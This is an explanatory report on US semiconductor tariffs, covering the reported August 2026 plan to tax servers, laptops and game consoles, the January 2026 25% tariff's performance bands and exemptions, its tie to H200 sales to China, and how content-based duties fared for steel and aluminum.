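# The Trump administration's August 2026 plan to extend US chip tariffs to servers, laptops and game consoles

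## What was reported in August 2026, and what a chip tariff is

On August 27, 2026, Politico reported that the Trump administration was considering a broad new tariff, or import tax, on semiconductors, the chips that process and store data in electronic devices. One version under discussion would tax both chips and many of the goods that contain them. Politico gave laptops, game consoles and data center servers as examples. The plan would go well beyond the 25% tariff that President Donald Trump imposed in January 2026, which covered a narrow group of advanced chips and products containing them and exempted those used in US data centers.

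Politico's report, which *Trump Trade* (de Sa-Mota, 2026) attributes to Ari Hawkins and Gabby Miller, relied on eight unnamed people familiar with the talks. Nearly all the public detail about the plan comes from those eight people. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*, four of them described the structure that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favors, in which each company could import a certain volume of chips tariff-free, depending on how much production it commits to in the United States. Commerce officials had also indicated in private talks that the exemptions in the January tariff, including the one for data centers, might not carry over into the new tariff.

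Officials were also considering a phase-in period and separate tariff rates and import quotas for individual countries, according to *Trump administration weighs sweeping semiconductor tariffs* (Avcioglu, 2026). It is unclear how the country quotas would fit with the company quotas. A South Korean chipmaker such as Samsung could in principle face one limit on its own duty-free chips and another on South Korea's.

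The administration had not settled the rate, the list of products or a starting date, and Politico's sources thought the framework could change substantially within weeks or months. Extending the tariffs to finished goods was only one option, though some headlines made it sound more certain. GosuGamers' *U.S. reportedly weighing a new round of tariffs impacting gaming hardware* quotes Politico's description of "one tariff approach under consideration" that would hit "potentially many of the goods" made with chips.

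Mint's *Is Donald Trump administration considering a new round of tariffs on semiconductors?* prints a response from White House spokesman Kush Desai that neither confirms nor denies the plan. Desai called reshoring, the return of manufacturing to the United States, "a top priority for President Trump" and credited the president's policies with hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in chipmaking.

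Mint's *Trump administration weighs semiconductor tariffs; tech industry warns of AI setback* reports that technology companies had been meeting Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, to ask for something closer to the January tariff with its wide exemptions. One official at an industry group described the proposal to Politico as "kneecapping yourself at the starting line." People who talk to reporters about an unfinished policy often hope to change it. That is no reason to disbelieve the account, but opponents of the plan had a strong incentive to publicize its harshest version.

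### What officials have confirmed

Reuters said in a story carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that it could not immediately verify Politico's report and that neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had immediately responded to its questions. Reuters also noted that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, had said in May that no new chip tariffs were imminent, though he thought duties were important for bringing chip production back to the US.

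Lutnick partly confirmed the report six days later, in a CNBC interview on September 2. He said the administration was working on a "targeted, thoughtful tariff policy" for chips, which he summarized as "if you build here, you don't pay". The interviewer asked whether Politico was right that he wanted to link foreign companies' relief to their investment in US chipmaking. "Yeah. It's exactly right," he replied (The Korea Times, 2026, *Lutnick*). He cited the administration's treatment of imported medicines as the model.

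Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on the record that a new chip tariff was in preparation and that investment would earn relief from it. He gave no details of rates or scope, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Administration Working On Semiconductor Tariff Framework, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick Says*, so Politico's sources are the only basis for the reported coverage of laptops, consoles and servers, the country quotas and the possible end of the data-center exemption. The presidential office of South Korea, home to two of the world's largest memory-chip makers, said the next day that it did not believe the Americans had set specific details, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump gov't considering 'targeted' tariff policy for semiconductors, Korea 'closely monitoring' issues*.

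The general direction, however, had been official policy for seven months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026), which announced the January tariff, warned that Trump might "in the near future" impose broader tariffs on chips and their derivative products. A derivative product is one made with the taxed good, so a server or a laptop can count as a derivative of the chips inside it. The legal text, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), better known as Proclamation 11002, sets out a two-phase plan that Lutnick had recommended to Trump. The January tariff was part of the first phase. The second, to follow once trade negotiations had ended, would bring broader tariffs at "a rate of duty that is significant" and an offset program for companies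 that invest in US chip production.

Given that text, Politico's article was less surprising than much of the coverage suggested. The new details were which everyday products officials had in mind, how a quota might work, and a hint that data centers could lose their protection. In the same proclamation, Trump had ordered Lutnick to report to him by July 1 on the market for data-center chips, so that he could decide whether to modify the tariff. On August 27, the day of Politico's report, Stan (2026) noted in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* that no such review had appeared in public.

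As of November 26, the administration had yet to announce the wider chip tariffs, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. Greer had proposed a separate set of tariffs under another law on November 25. That proposal largely spares chips, servers and personal computers but not game consoles, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*.

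### Who pays a tariff

When goods enter the United States, the company importing them legally owes the tariff to US Customs and Border Protection. The foreign factory owes nothing unless it is also the importer, and the foreign government owes nothing.

Most tariffs, including the January tariff, are ad valorem duties, which means the importer pays a percentage of the customs value it declares. Customs value is normally the price the importer paid the exporter for the goods, excluding international shipping and insurance. It is usually well below the retail price. If a retailer imports a laptop for $600 and sells it for $900, a 25% duty (the January rate) comes to $150, because the duty applies to the $600.

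The law does not determine who ultimately bears that $150. The retailer can keep its price at $900 and give up half of its $300 margin, raise the price, or press the manufacturer for a discount. Usually the result is a mix of these. If the manufacturer cuts its price to $550, the duty drops to $137.50, and the laptop costs the retailer $687.50 instead of $750. Economists call the share of a tariff that reaches the buyer as a higher price the pass-through. If the retailer in this example got no discount and raised its price by $90, pass-through would be 60%.

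A broad chip tariff would raise the cost of data centers, and consumers would eventually pay, according to *Section 232 Semiconductor Tariffs Could Undermine US Economic Growth* (2026) from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that argues against such tariffs. Dan Anthony, who runs the small-business campaign We Pay the Tariffs, said of the November proposals that customers cannot afford further price increases and small firms cannot afford to absorb the duties, in Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026). ITIF and Anthony are both advocates, and their claims are not measurements.

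Tariffs can also raise the price of goods made in the United States. In The Star's *Trump mulls tariffs on foreign electronics based on number of chips* (2025), Michael Strain, an economist at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argued that an earlier proposal to tax electronics according to the chips in them would probably have this effect, because American manufacturers would pay more for imported inputs. This is especially relevant to chips, because a server assembled in Texas may contain processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

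### How a chip reaches an American data center

Many of the best-known American chip companies, including Nvidia and AMD, are fabless, meaning they design chips and pay other companies to manufacture them. A chip factory is called a fab, short for fabrication plant, and a company that runs fabs to make other firms' designs is a foundry. The largest foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, which has 73% of the world market according to Gizmodo's *President Trump's Love of Tariffs Comes Into Conflict*. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), citing a US trade agency, notes that Apple also depends on TSMC.

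Engineers in California, for example, design an AI processor and send the design to TSMC, which builds up the circuits layer by layer on silicon discs, mostly in Taiwan. Another plant cuts each disc into many chips, mounts each chip on a base that connects it to the rest of the computer, and tests it, a stage called packaging. Much of the most advanced packaging takes place in Taiwan, and Malaysia is a large center for the ordinary kind. An AI processor also has stacks of fast memory beside it, for which South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung are leading suppliers. The finished part goes to a server assembler, often a Taiwanese contract manufacturer such as Foxconn or Quanta with plants in Taiwan, Mexico and, increasingly, the United States. Workers there fit it onto boards and add power supplies, cooling and network equipment. In many cases, the processor enters the United States only after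 it has been built into a server.

Laptops and phones follow a similar path to different assembly plants. Mint reports that Apple has moved some of its assembly to India and Vietnam, and that HP has moved its US-bound computer production out of China.

This route explains much of the interest in taxing finished products. Industry figures told 聯合新聞網, in *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, that Taiwanese chip companies ship mainly to assemblers, so customers further down the chain usually have to weigh the duty unless the chips go straight to the United States. Many data-center chips enter the country already inside other products, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. A tariff on loose chips alone would miss them. The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units,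 the trade category that includes servers, in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026), *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. The data-center exemption spared nearly all of these imports from the January tariff.

It also means a tariff on "foreign" chips affects American companies. An Nvidia processor is an American design, but customs treats it as an import.

The United States buys so much from abroad because it uses far more chips than it makes. It consumes about a quarter of the world's semiconductors and fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs, according to the White House proclamation. CSIS puts the American share of world fab capacity at about 12%, which taken alone would suggest that American fabs could cover about half of domestic demand. The 10% figure is probably lower partly because it counts only chips "fully" manufactured in the country,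 which would exclude a chip made in an American fab and packaged in Asia. American fabs also sell abroad. Dependence on foreign supply is even greater for the most advanced chips, since Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's supply, according to Mint's summary of Politico.

Cost is a large part of the reason. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a right-leaning think tank, wants supply chains to be less exposed to a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but he told Politico that making many of these chips in America would be "really expensive" because so many other places can do it more cheaply. Advanced fabs also take years to build, and experienced staff are scarce. Trade policy gave companies little reason to manufacture in America either. Under a 1996 international agreement, the United States and most other large trading nations stopped charging ordinary duties on chips and computers, and manufacturers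 spread the work across whichever countries did each step best.

### Timeline to August 2026

The administration considered finished electronics from the start. Its first chip measure was an investigation under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Initiates Section 232 National Security Investigation* (2025) explained that the inquiry included downstream products that contain chips. The White House exempted computers and phones from its "reciprocal" tariffs in the same month the inquiry was announced. MPR News' *Trump mulls semiconductor levies after lifting reciprocal tariffs on electronics* (2025) quotes a post Trump wrote then, saying the inquiry would look at the "WHOLE ELECTRONICS SUPPLY CHAIN".

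- April 2025: The Commerce Department opened the chip investigation on April 1, and on April 11 the White House exempted computers, smartphones and some other electronics from the reciprocal tariffs, as Orbitax's *Trump Administration Provides Reciprocal Tariff Exceptions for Computers, Smartphones, and Other Electronics* sets out.
- August 6, 2025: Trump threatened a tariff of about 100% on chips, with "no charge" for companies building in the United States, according to Fortune (2025).
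- January 14, 2026: Trump signed Proclamation 11002, and the January tariff took effect the next day.
- August 27, 2026: Politico reported that a broader tariff, possibly covering servers, laptops and game consoles, was under discussion.

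## What the January 2026 tariff covers and what it exempts

The 25% duty in Proclamation 11002 applies to products from every country and has no expiry date. The annex to the White House text, which amends the US tariff schedule, limits the duty to products that fall under one of three customs codes, contain a processor within one of two narrow performance ranges, and are not intended for one of seven exempt uses. Most of the AI servers that American data centers now buy are not covered because their processors are too fast for either range. Their owners do not need the data-center exemption, so it matters much less under the January tariff than most coverage of the August plan implied.

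### The three customs codes

Importers must give every product a number from the Harmonized Tariff Schedule, the official list of goods and their duties. The January tariff applies to three subheadings, all for computers and computer parts. A Federal Reserve study of AI-related imports (2026) uses the same three, with an Nvidia product as an example of each.

| Subheading | Goods | Example |
|---|---|---|
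| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | DGX server |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | HGX baseboard, which holds several AI processors |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | GeForce RTX graphics card |

The annex omits heading 8542, which covers loose chips, so a processor imported by itself appears to escape the duty. This probably matters little, since AI processors are usually shipped on a board or inside a server, but it makes the January "chip tariff" in practice a tariff on computers and computer parts that contain particular chips. The 25% duty applies to the whole article, so the importer of a server with a covered processor also pays duty on the server's memory and power supplies.

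Free trade agreements give no relief. An importer bringing a covered server from Mexico pays the same 25% as one bringing it from Taiwan.

### How the annex measures a chip

The three codes alone would cover a wide range of ordinary equipment, but the annex narrows them using two measurements from US export controls.

Total processing performance, or TPP, combines the number of calculations a chip can do each second with the length of the numbers it uses. Running an AI model consists largely of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. A chip can do this faster with short numbers, say 8 bits long, than with more precise 16-bit ones, so a raw count of operations would flatter a chip rated on short numbers. TPP corrects for that:

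TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The result is therefore the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits. In the annex's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits comes to 4,800, as does 300 trillion at 16 bits.

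If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The calculation leaves out "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Nvidia's headline figures often include it, which doubles them. The test applies to each chip separately, so a server with eight processors does not get a score eight times as high.

The other measurement, total DRAM bandwidth, is how fast the chip can exchange data with its working memory, in gigabytes per second (GB/s). A fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time. The total includes memory packaged with the processor and memory chips mounted near it, but excludes memory reached over a link to other equipment.

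To be taxable, a chip must meet both conditions in the same band:

- First band: TPP above 14,000 and below 17,500, with bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 GB/s.
- Second band: TPP above 20,800 and below 21,100, with bandwidth above 5,800 and below 6,200 GB/s.

### Which chips fall inside

The White House fact sheet gives two examples of taxed chips, the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the standard H200 with sparsity, which is 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. With memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, the H200 is well within the first band. The same calculation using AMD's published figures puts the MI325X in the second.

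| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | TPP | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 (standard module) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Inside first band |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Inside second band |
| Nvidia H100 (standard module) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Outside: memory too slow |
| AMD MI300X | 2,615 | about 20,900 | 5,300 | Outside: memory too slow |
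| Nvidia H200 NVL (plug-in card) | about 1,670 | about 13,400 | 4,800 | Outside: TPP too low |
| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Outside: too fast on both |

The H100 has the same computing speed as the H200 and falls outside the tariff only because its memory is slower. AMD's MI300X differs from the MI325X in the same way. Even one version of the H200, a lower-power card that Nvidia sells for ordinary server racks, seems to fall just short of the first band, based on published figures.

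The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H200's Hopper generation. The B200's TPP is more than twice the H200's, and Nvidia's later processors are faster still. The tariff on "advanced" chips therefore does not cover the most advanced ones, which would be a very odd choice if the aim were to move AI processor manufacturing to the United States.

### The link to sales in China

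The bands make sense when read alongside a decision about exports. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that 25% of the sales would be "paid to" the United States. On January 13, the day before he signed the proclamation, the Bureau of Industry and Security released an export rule to carry out the first half of that promise. According to *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), a guide to both measures by the law firm Mayer Brown, the bureau stopped presuming it would refuse licenses for the H200, the MI325X and weaker chips, and began to consider applications case by case.

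Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the product before export. The exporter must also certify that the total TPP it has sent to China and Macau is less than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there.

The testing condition allows the United States to collect the money through a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a chip that went straight from there to China would never pass through US customs. Because the chip must be tested in the United States, the exporter has to import it first. The exporter then owes the 25% duty, since a chip bound for China has no exempt use in the United States. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, describes this sequence and concludes that the duty would be unlikely to apply to chips that stay in the country.

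US customs ordinarily refunds most of the duty on imported goods that are later exported, which is known as drawback. The proclamation rules out drawback for the January tariff. Without that rule, Nvidia could have recovered nearly all of the duty it paid on chips it brought into the country and then exported.

The administration probably used an import duty to take a share of export sales because the Constitution bars Congress from taxing exports. Collecting the money when the chips enter the country avoids that problem, at least in form. The administration had already tried a more direct method. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* describes a reported August 2025 deal in which Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China.

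The duty also doesn't necessarily equal Trump's 25% of the sale, because it applies to the customs value rather than the price a Chinese customer eventually pays. If Nvidia declared a chip at $20,000 on import and sold it in China for $30,000, the duty would be $5,000, or about 17% of the sale.

The tariff also does not cover every chip that the export rule allows. The rule permits applications for chips weaker than the H200, which nominally include the H100. An importer would owe no January tariff on an H100 brought in for testing and then sent to China, because the chip's memory is too slow for the first band. But Mayer Brown points out that a company that brings covered chips into the United States before selling them abroad must pay the tariff even if the buyer is in a friendly country.

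Six months into the tariff, on July 14, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports. A 25% duty on $2.4 billion would be $600 million, though the customs value of the goods may well have been lower.

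About 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong at that point, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. For any that had gone through the United States for testing, the duty would have been due on arrival in the country, whether or not a Chinese buyer ever received them.

### The seven exempt uses

A product inside the bands can still enter without the duty if it is for one of the following uses:

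- US data centers, which the annex defines by size
- Repairs or replacements carried out in the United States
- Research and development in the United States
- Startups in the United States
- Consumer electronics outside data centers, including gaming, personal computing, workstations, professional visualization and cars
- Civil industrial equipment outside data centers, such as factory robots
- The US public sector

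Two of these exemptions are broader than they sound. One is for startups, which the tariff defines as "emerging growth companies". In securities law, that term broadly means companies with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion that are private or have been publicly traded for no more than five years. A business with 2,000 employees and $900 million in sales could qualify. The best-known AI developers, such as OpenAI, have far too much revenue.

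Research and development includes any systematic use of knowledge to produce useful "materials, devices, services or methods", along with the design and improvement of prototypes. Training a new AI model seems to fit that description, but running a finished model for paying customers would be much harder to describe as research.

The proclamation also lets Lutnick exempt any other use that he determines would strengthen the US technology supply chain or domestic manufacturing of products made with chips, and he may weigh whatever factors he considers relevant. He could probably help smaller data centers this way without a new proclamation. The text doesn't give him the power to remove any of the seven exemptions, a decision that belongs to the president.

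### Who qualifies for the data-center exemption

Under the annex, a US data center is a facility that requires "greater than 100 megawatts (MW) of new load", or electricity demand, for AI work. That work can be training models, running them (inference), simulation, or generating synthetic data. A facility with 100 megawatts or less of new AI load doesn't qualify, however much power it uses for other purposes.

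If a company builds a new 300-megawatt campus for AI, the exemption applies. It does not apply if the campus already draws 250 megawatts and the company is adding 50 for AI, because only 50 megawatts are new. It also does not apply if the whole campus is new but 220 megawatts will power ordinary websites and file storage, leaving 80 for AI. The annex does not define "facility", so it is unclear whether a campus of six separate 50-megawatt buildings would qualify. The owner would presumably argue that the whole campus is the facility, which seems the more natural reading.

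A 40-megawatt facility is too small for the data center exemption. If a large, established company fills it with H200 servers and rents them to business customers, it owes the 25% tariff on each server. Other exemptions might still cover some of its equipment, such as replacement parts or machines it uses for research. The company could also buy B200 servers, which fall outside the tariff's bands and are not taxed at a facility of any size. The January tariff therefore gives owners of small data centers a reason to choose newer, faster imported processors over older imported ones, which does not help American chipmaking.

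A qualifying startup can import H200 servers for its own use without paying the tariff, no matter how little power they draw. But many young AI companies rent their computing instead. If a large cloud company imports servers for a 40-megawatt site and rents them entirely to startups, it could argue that the servers are "for use by startups". It is unclear whether US customs would accept that argument.

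A university laboratory cluster used for research qualifies for the research and development exemption, and a public university may also be able to use the public-sector exemption. A server that handles only payroll would not count as research.

Small and medium-sized commercial data centers are thus the main American users still exposed to the duty. For example, a bank that runs H200 servers in its own 5-megawatt computer room is too large to qualify as a startup. Its daily fraud checks are not a consumer use and probably do not count as research.

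Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants the government to close this gap. In CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), he asks it to drop the 100-megawatt minimum and keep the exemption in any later chip tariff. CCIA's members would save money if the government did both, but he has a fair point about the minimum. It is hard to see why a 120-megawatt facility would contribute to the US technology supply chain but a 90-megawatt one would not.

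### How an importer claims an exemption

The importer makes the claim by adding a second code to the ordinary one in the customs declaration. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* lists nine of these codes. Code 9903.79.01 is for products that owe the 25%. Code 9903.79.02 is for products under the three subheadings whose chips fall outside the bands. The remaining seven, 9903.79.03 to 9903.79.09, are for the seven exempt uses, starting with data centers. Every code except 9903.79.01 carries a rate of zero.

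Suppose a company imports 100 servers, each containing eight standard H200s and declared at $300,000, for a total of $30 million. If the servers are going to a new 300-megawatt AI campus, the company enters them under heading 9903.79.03 and pays no duty. If they are going to a 40-megawatt facility and no other exemption applies, it enters them under 9903.79.01 and pays $7.5 million. B200 servers would enter under 9903.79.02 in both cases, and the company would pay nothing and would not need to state what they were for.

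Importers of ordinary office servers or graphics cards have to go through the same steps, since those goods fall under the same three subheadings, and they also use heading 9903.79.02.

White & Case noted in January that the instructions did not specify how importers should prove that a use is exempt. For other US tariffs that depend on how a buyer uses the goods, customs requires importers to keep and submit documents showing the actual use, and a careful importer would do the same here. The proclamation allows the Commerce Department to introduce formal end-use certificates.

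Server makers and distributors that import equipment to resell could find it hard to prove that the equipment qualifies for the exemption, because they would need reliable information from their customers about the size of the site and how much of its power is both new and for AI. The customs guidance has no rule for a server that moves to a smaller facility a year later.

### The July 1 review and the future of the exemptions

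Lutnick owed Trump an update on data-center chips by July 1, but it still does not appear to be public. On October 23, CCIA described the data-center exemption as under review.

Lutnick may still have met the deadline, because the proclamation required him to inform the president but not to publish what he said. Similarly, White & Case noted that in December 2025 the Commerce Department had sent Trump the findings of the investigation behind the tariff without releasing a public copy.

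The proclamation set no end date for the exemption, on July 1 or any other day, and the review could lead Trump to narrow the tariff, widen it or leave it alone. That is weaker than Stan's claim that the July report "determines whether [the exemption] survives". Companies can keep claiming all seven exemptions until Trump signs a change.

The August plan is the more serious threat because the January exemptions might not carry over. Tom's Hardware lists the exemptions for data centers, research, startups and consumer devices as at risk. "Carry over" suggests a new tariff without these exemptions, in which case Trump would not have to repeal anything in the January tariff.

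Lutnick's public remarks in September suggest the same but do not confirm it. Relief under the January tariff depends on how the importer will use the product, whereas under Lutnick's approach it would depend on what the company builds in America, so a data-center operator with no chip factory might get none. He did not rule out offering both kinds of relief.

### Did the exemption really shield $143.2 billion of imports?

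Hsiao wrote in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES that the $143.2 billion of computer processing units imported in the first half of 2026 came in almost untaxed because of the data-center exemption. The amount is plausible, but most of those imports probably avoided the tariff for a different reason.

Other trade figures are of similar size. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* cites a study by the Mexican bank Banamex, which put US server imports in the same six months at $72.2 billion from Taiwan and more than $60.4 billion from Mexico. Banamex gave the two countries a combined share of 70.5%, which implies a total of about $188 billion. Banamex must have counted a wider group of products than DIGITIMES did.

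The annex tests whether a product falls inside one of the two bands before it considers end use, so an importer needs an end-use exemption only for a product inside a band. A server built around B200s and an ordinary server with no AI processor both fall outside the bands and enter at a zero rate regardless of where they will be used. The exemption could therefore have shielded only the part of the $143.2 billion that contained an H200, an MI325X or a very similar chip.

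No public breakdown of the imports by chip seems to exist, but Nvidia's accounts suggest that this part was small. In the quarter to October 2025, the whole Hopper generation brought in about $2 billion, or 4%, of the company's roughly $51 billion in data-center revenue, and some of that came from chips outside the bands. If Hopper machines made up the same share of the $143.2 billion, about $5.7 billion of imports would have needed an exemption. It would have saved their importers about $1.4 billion in duty, compared with $35.8 billion for a 25% duty on the full amount. The $1.4 billion is a rough guess, since Nvidia's sales are worldwide and the import figures include other companies' servers. Even if the true number were three times as high, the exemption would account for only a small part of what DIGITIMES credited to it.

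Imported servers have also become much more expensive. CCIA found that the number of processing units arriving from Mexico fell by 24% in the year to August 2026, while their value more than doubled. That would be consistent with American buyers moving to the newest AI systems, though higher memory prices could explain some of the increase.

Servers were already avoiding other tariffs before the January 2026 tariff and its data-center exemption existed. The economist Michael Waugh, whose work appears in the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips*, calculated that AI-related imports faced an average tariff of 4.5% in 2025, against 12.1% for other goods. Exemptions, mainly one for consumer electronics, covered about 69% of the AI-related imports. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise says AI equipment entered nearly tariff-free largely because Trump left it out of his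 global tariffs in 2025.

Ending only the exemption would therefore have a modest effect. Operators of large data centers would start paying 25% on H200 and MI325X systems, which fewer of them want each year, but would still import Blackwell servers at a zero rate. To tax those servers, Trump would have to widen the bands, remove them, or add servers to the list regardless of which chips they contain. The August plan, as Politico described it, would do something like this.

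In that case the exemption would become extremely valuable, because without it most of the $143.2 billion would be taxable and a large AI campus would have no obvious way to avoid the tariff. The published warnings about the cost of losing the exemption are based on this case. CCIA's estimate, for example, is for a 25% tariff on semiconductors and servers in general, so it combines the effects of taxing more products and losing the exemption.

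## Taxing products that contain chips

A tariff on loose chips misses most of the foreign chips Americans buy, because customs classifies each product as a whole. When a phone arrives from China, its chips, camera and battery do not appear separately in the trade figures or on the duty bill.

Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, estimated the value of the chips that the United States imports inside other goods. The country used about $156 billion of chips in 2024. American fabs produced about $68 billion and the country imported $40 billion as chips, so roughly $50 billion must have come inside other goods. The real amount was probably larger, because the calculation leaves out the chips that American fabs export, which came to more than $13 billion in 2023 for China and South Korea alone. The estimate also predates much of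 the boom in AI server imports.

Taxing only loose chips would give companies a reason to assemble their products abroad. Suppose a laptop contains $240 of foreign chips. With a 25% tariff on loose chips, a company that assembles the laptop in Texas pays $60 in duty, while a rival that assembles it in Vietnam and ships it to the US finished pays nothing. Miller points out that American factories use nearly all imported loose chips to make goods such as cars and medical devices, so the tariff would fall mainly on those factories.

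The administration had noticed the gap by April 2025. When it exempted phones and computers from the reciprocal tariffs, Lutnick said they would be "included in the semiconductor tariffs" instead, as Fortune (2025) reported. He expected those tariffs in a month or two.

### Which products to tax, and on what value

The obvious remedy is to also tax products made with chips, which Proclamation 11002 calls derivative products. The proclamation sets no general minimum for how much of a product must consist of chips, so a car, a dishwasher and an electric toothbrush could all qualify. The government therefore has to choose which products to tax and how much of each product's value to count.

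A duty on a product's full customs value applies to the screen, the case and the cost of assembly as well as the chips, while a chip-content duty applies only to the value of the chips. If a toothbrush has a customs value of $40 and contains $1 of chips, a 25% duty on its full value is $10, while a 25% chip-content duty is 25 cents.

A duty on the full value of everything containing a chip would be close to a general tariff on electrical goods, so in practice this method needs a list of products. The January tariff lists three customs codes, which the performance bands narrow further. A newer tariff on goods made with polysilicon, the purified silicon in solar cells and chip wafers, also uses a list. White & Case's *President Trump orders tariffs and price floors in polysilicon Section 232 action* describes a 15% duty on selected derivative products from December 4, 2026. Every downstream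 product on that list is a solar component, although the proclamation's main justification is the security of chip supplies.

Lists are easy to administer, but they can separate similar products. For example, Greer's November proposals spare personal computers but not game consoles, although a modern console contains much the same kinds of chips as a gaming PC.

### The September 2025 proposal

In September 2025, the Commerce Department was considering a tariff on the chips inside imported devices, three people told Reuters. It would have charged a percentage of the chips' estimated value, on products from toothbrushes to laptops. One of the three said the preliminary rates were 25% in general and 15% for electronics from Japan and the European Union.

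The proposal would have taxed chips according to their value, so the headline's description of a tariff based on the "number of chips" is misleading. A duty per chip would be the same for a 50-cent power regulator as for a $30,000 AI processor.

The sources did not explain who would estimate that value. The Commerce Department could have published a standard chip share for each type of product, say 40% for laptops, so that importers would not have needed to know anything about the individual chips. Requiring importers to make the estimate themselves would have made the system far harder to run.

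The administration has not adopted the proposal. When it imposed the January tariff four months later, it taxed the full value of the products it covered.

### What happened with steel and aluminum

The government has already taxed some imports based on what they contain. Beginning in June 2025, it applied its 50% metals tariff to many products made with steel or aluminum, but only to the value of the metal.

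The National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The New Rules* explains why this proved unworkable. Customs told importers to rely on the invoice for the metal, but a company that buys a finished machine often has no such invoice. The foreign manufacturer may not have a usable one either, because it buys steel from several suppliers and pools it in one inventory. Importers had to choose between mill invoices, supplier invoices and internal accounts, and defend the choice if customs challenged it.

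Importers also faced conflicting definitions of metal content. According to Thompson Hine (2026), earlier customs guidance referred to the price the buyer paid for the metal. But Mondaq's *CBP Guidance Regarding Section 232 Dutiable Metal Content Valuation* reports that officials later told brokers informally to start with the price of the whole product and subtract only the cost of separate parts made of other materials. Importers could not subtract the cost of machining or coating the metal.

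Suppose a $100 tool contains $20 of steel and $30 of plastic parts, and the remaining $50 is the cost of shaping the steel. A 50% duty is $10 if it applies only to the price of the steel, and $35 if it applies to the price of the tool minus the plastic parts. If the importer could not establish the steel content, customs charged the duty on the whole tool, which came to $50.

Trump abandoned the content method on April 2, 2026. Proclamation 11021, *Strengthening Actions Taken To Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (Federal Register, 2026), applies the metals duties to a product's full customs value. Goods made almost entirely of metal generally face a 50% duty, and many products with less metal face 25%. Most products with less than 15% metal by weight are exempt.

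The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports* (2026) presents the change as a way to stop importers from paying duty on "an artificially low foreign price". The administration also added a few dozen products to the tariff list and removed hundreds of others, according to White & Case's *United States modifies steel, aluminum, and copper Section 232 tariffs*.

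Many importers paid more under the lower rate. Changing the duty from 50% of the metal's value to 25% of the product's value raises it whenever the metal is worth less than half of the product. On a $100 product with $20 of metal, the duty rises from $10 to $25.

The government could copy much of this system for chips, but not the weight threshold. Chips weigh so little that almost no product would reach 15%. A threshold based on value would work better, but importers would then have to estimate the chips' value closely enough to show whether their product exceeds the threshold.

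### The duty on a server, a laptop and a console

The figures below illustrate a 25% tariff using assumed customs values and chip shares. The real chip shares for laptops and consoles may be higher because memory prices are high.

| Product | Customs value | Assumed chip share | Value of chips | Duty on full value | Duty on chip content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI server | $300,000 | 80% | $240,000 | $75,000 | $60,000 |
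| Laptop | $600 | 40% | $240 | $150 | $60 |
| Game console | $400 | 30% | $120 | $100 | $30 |

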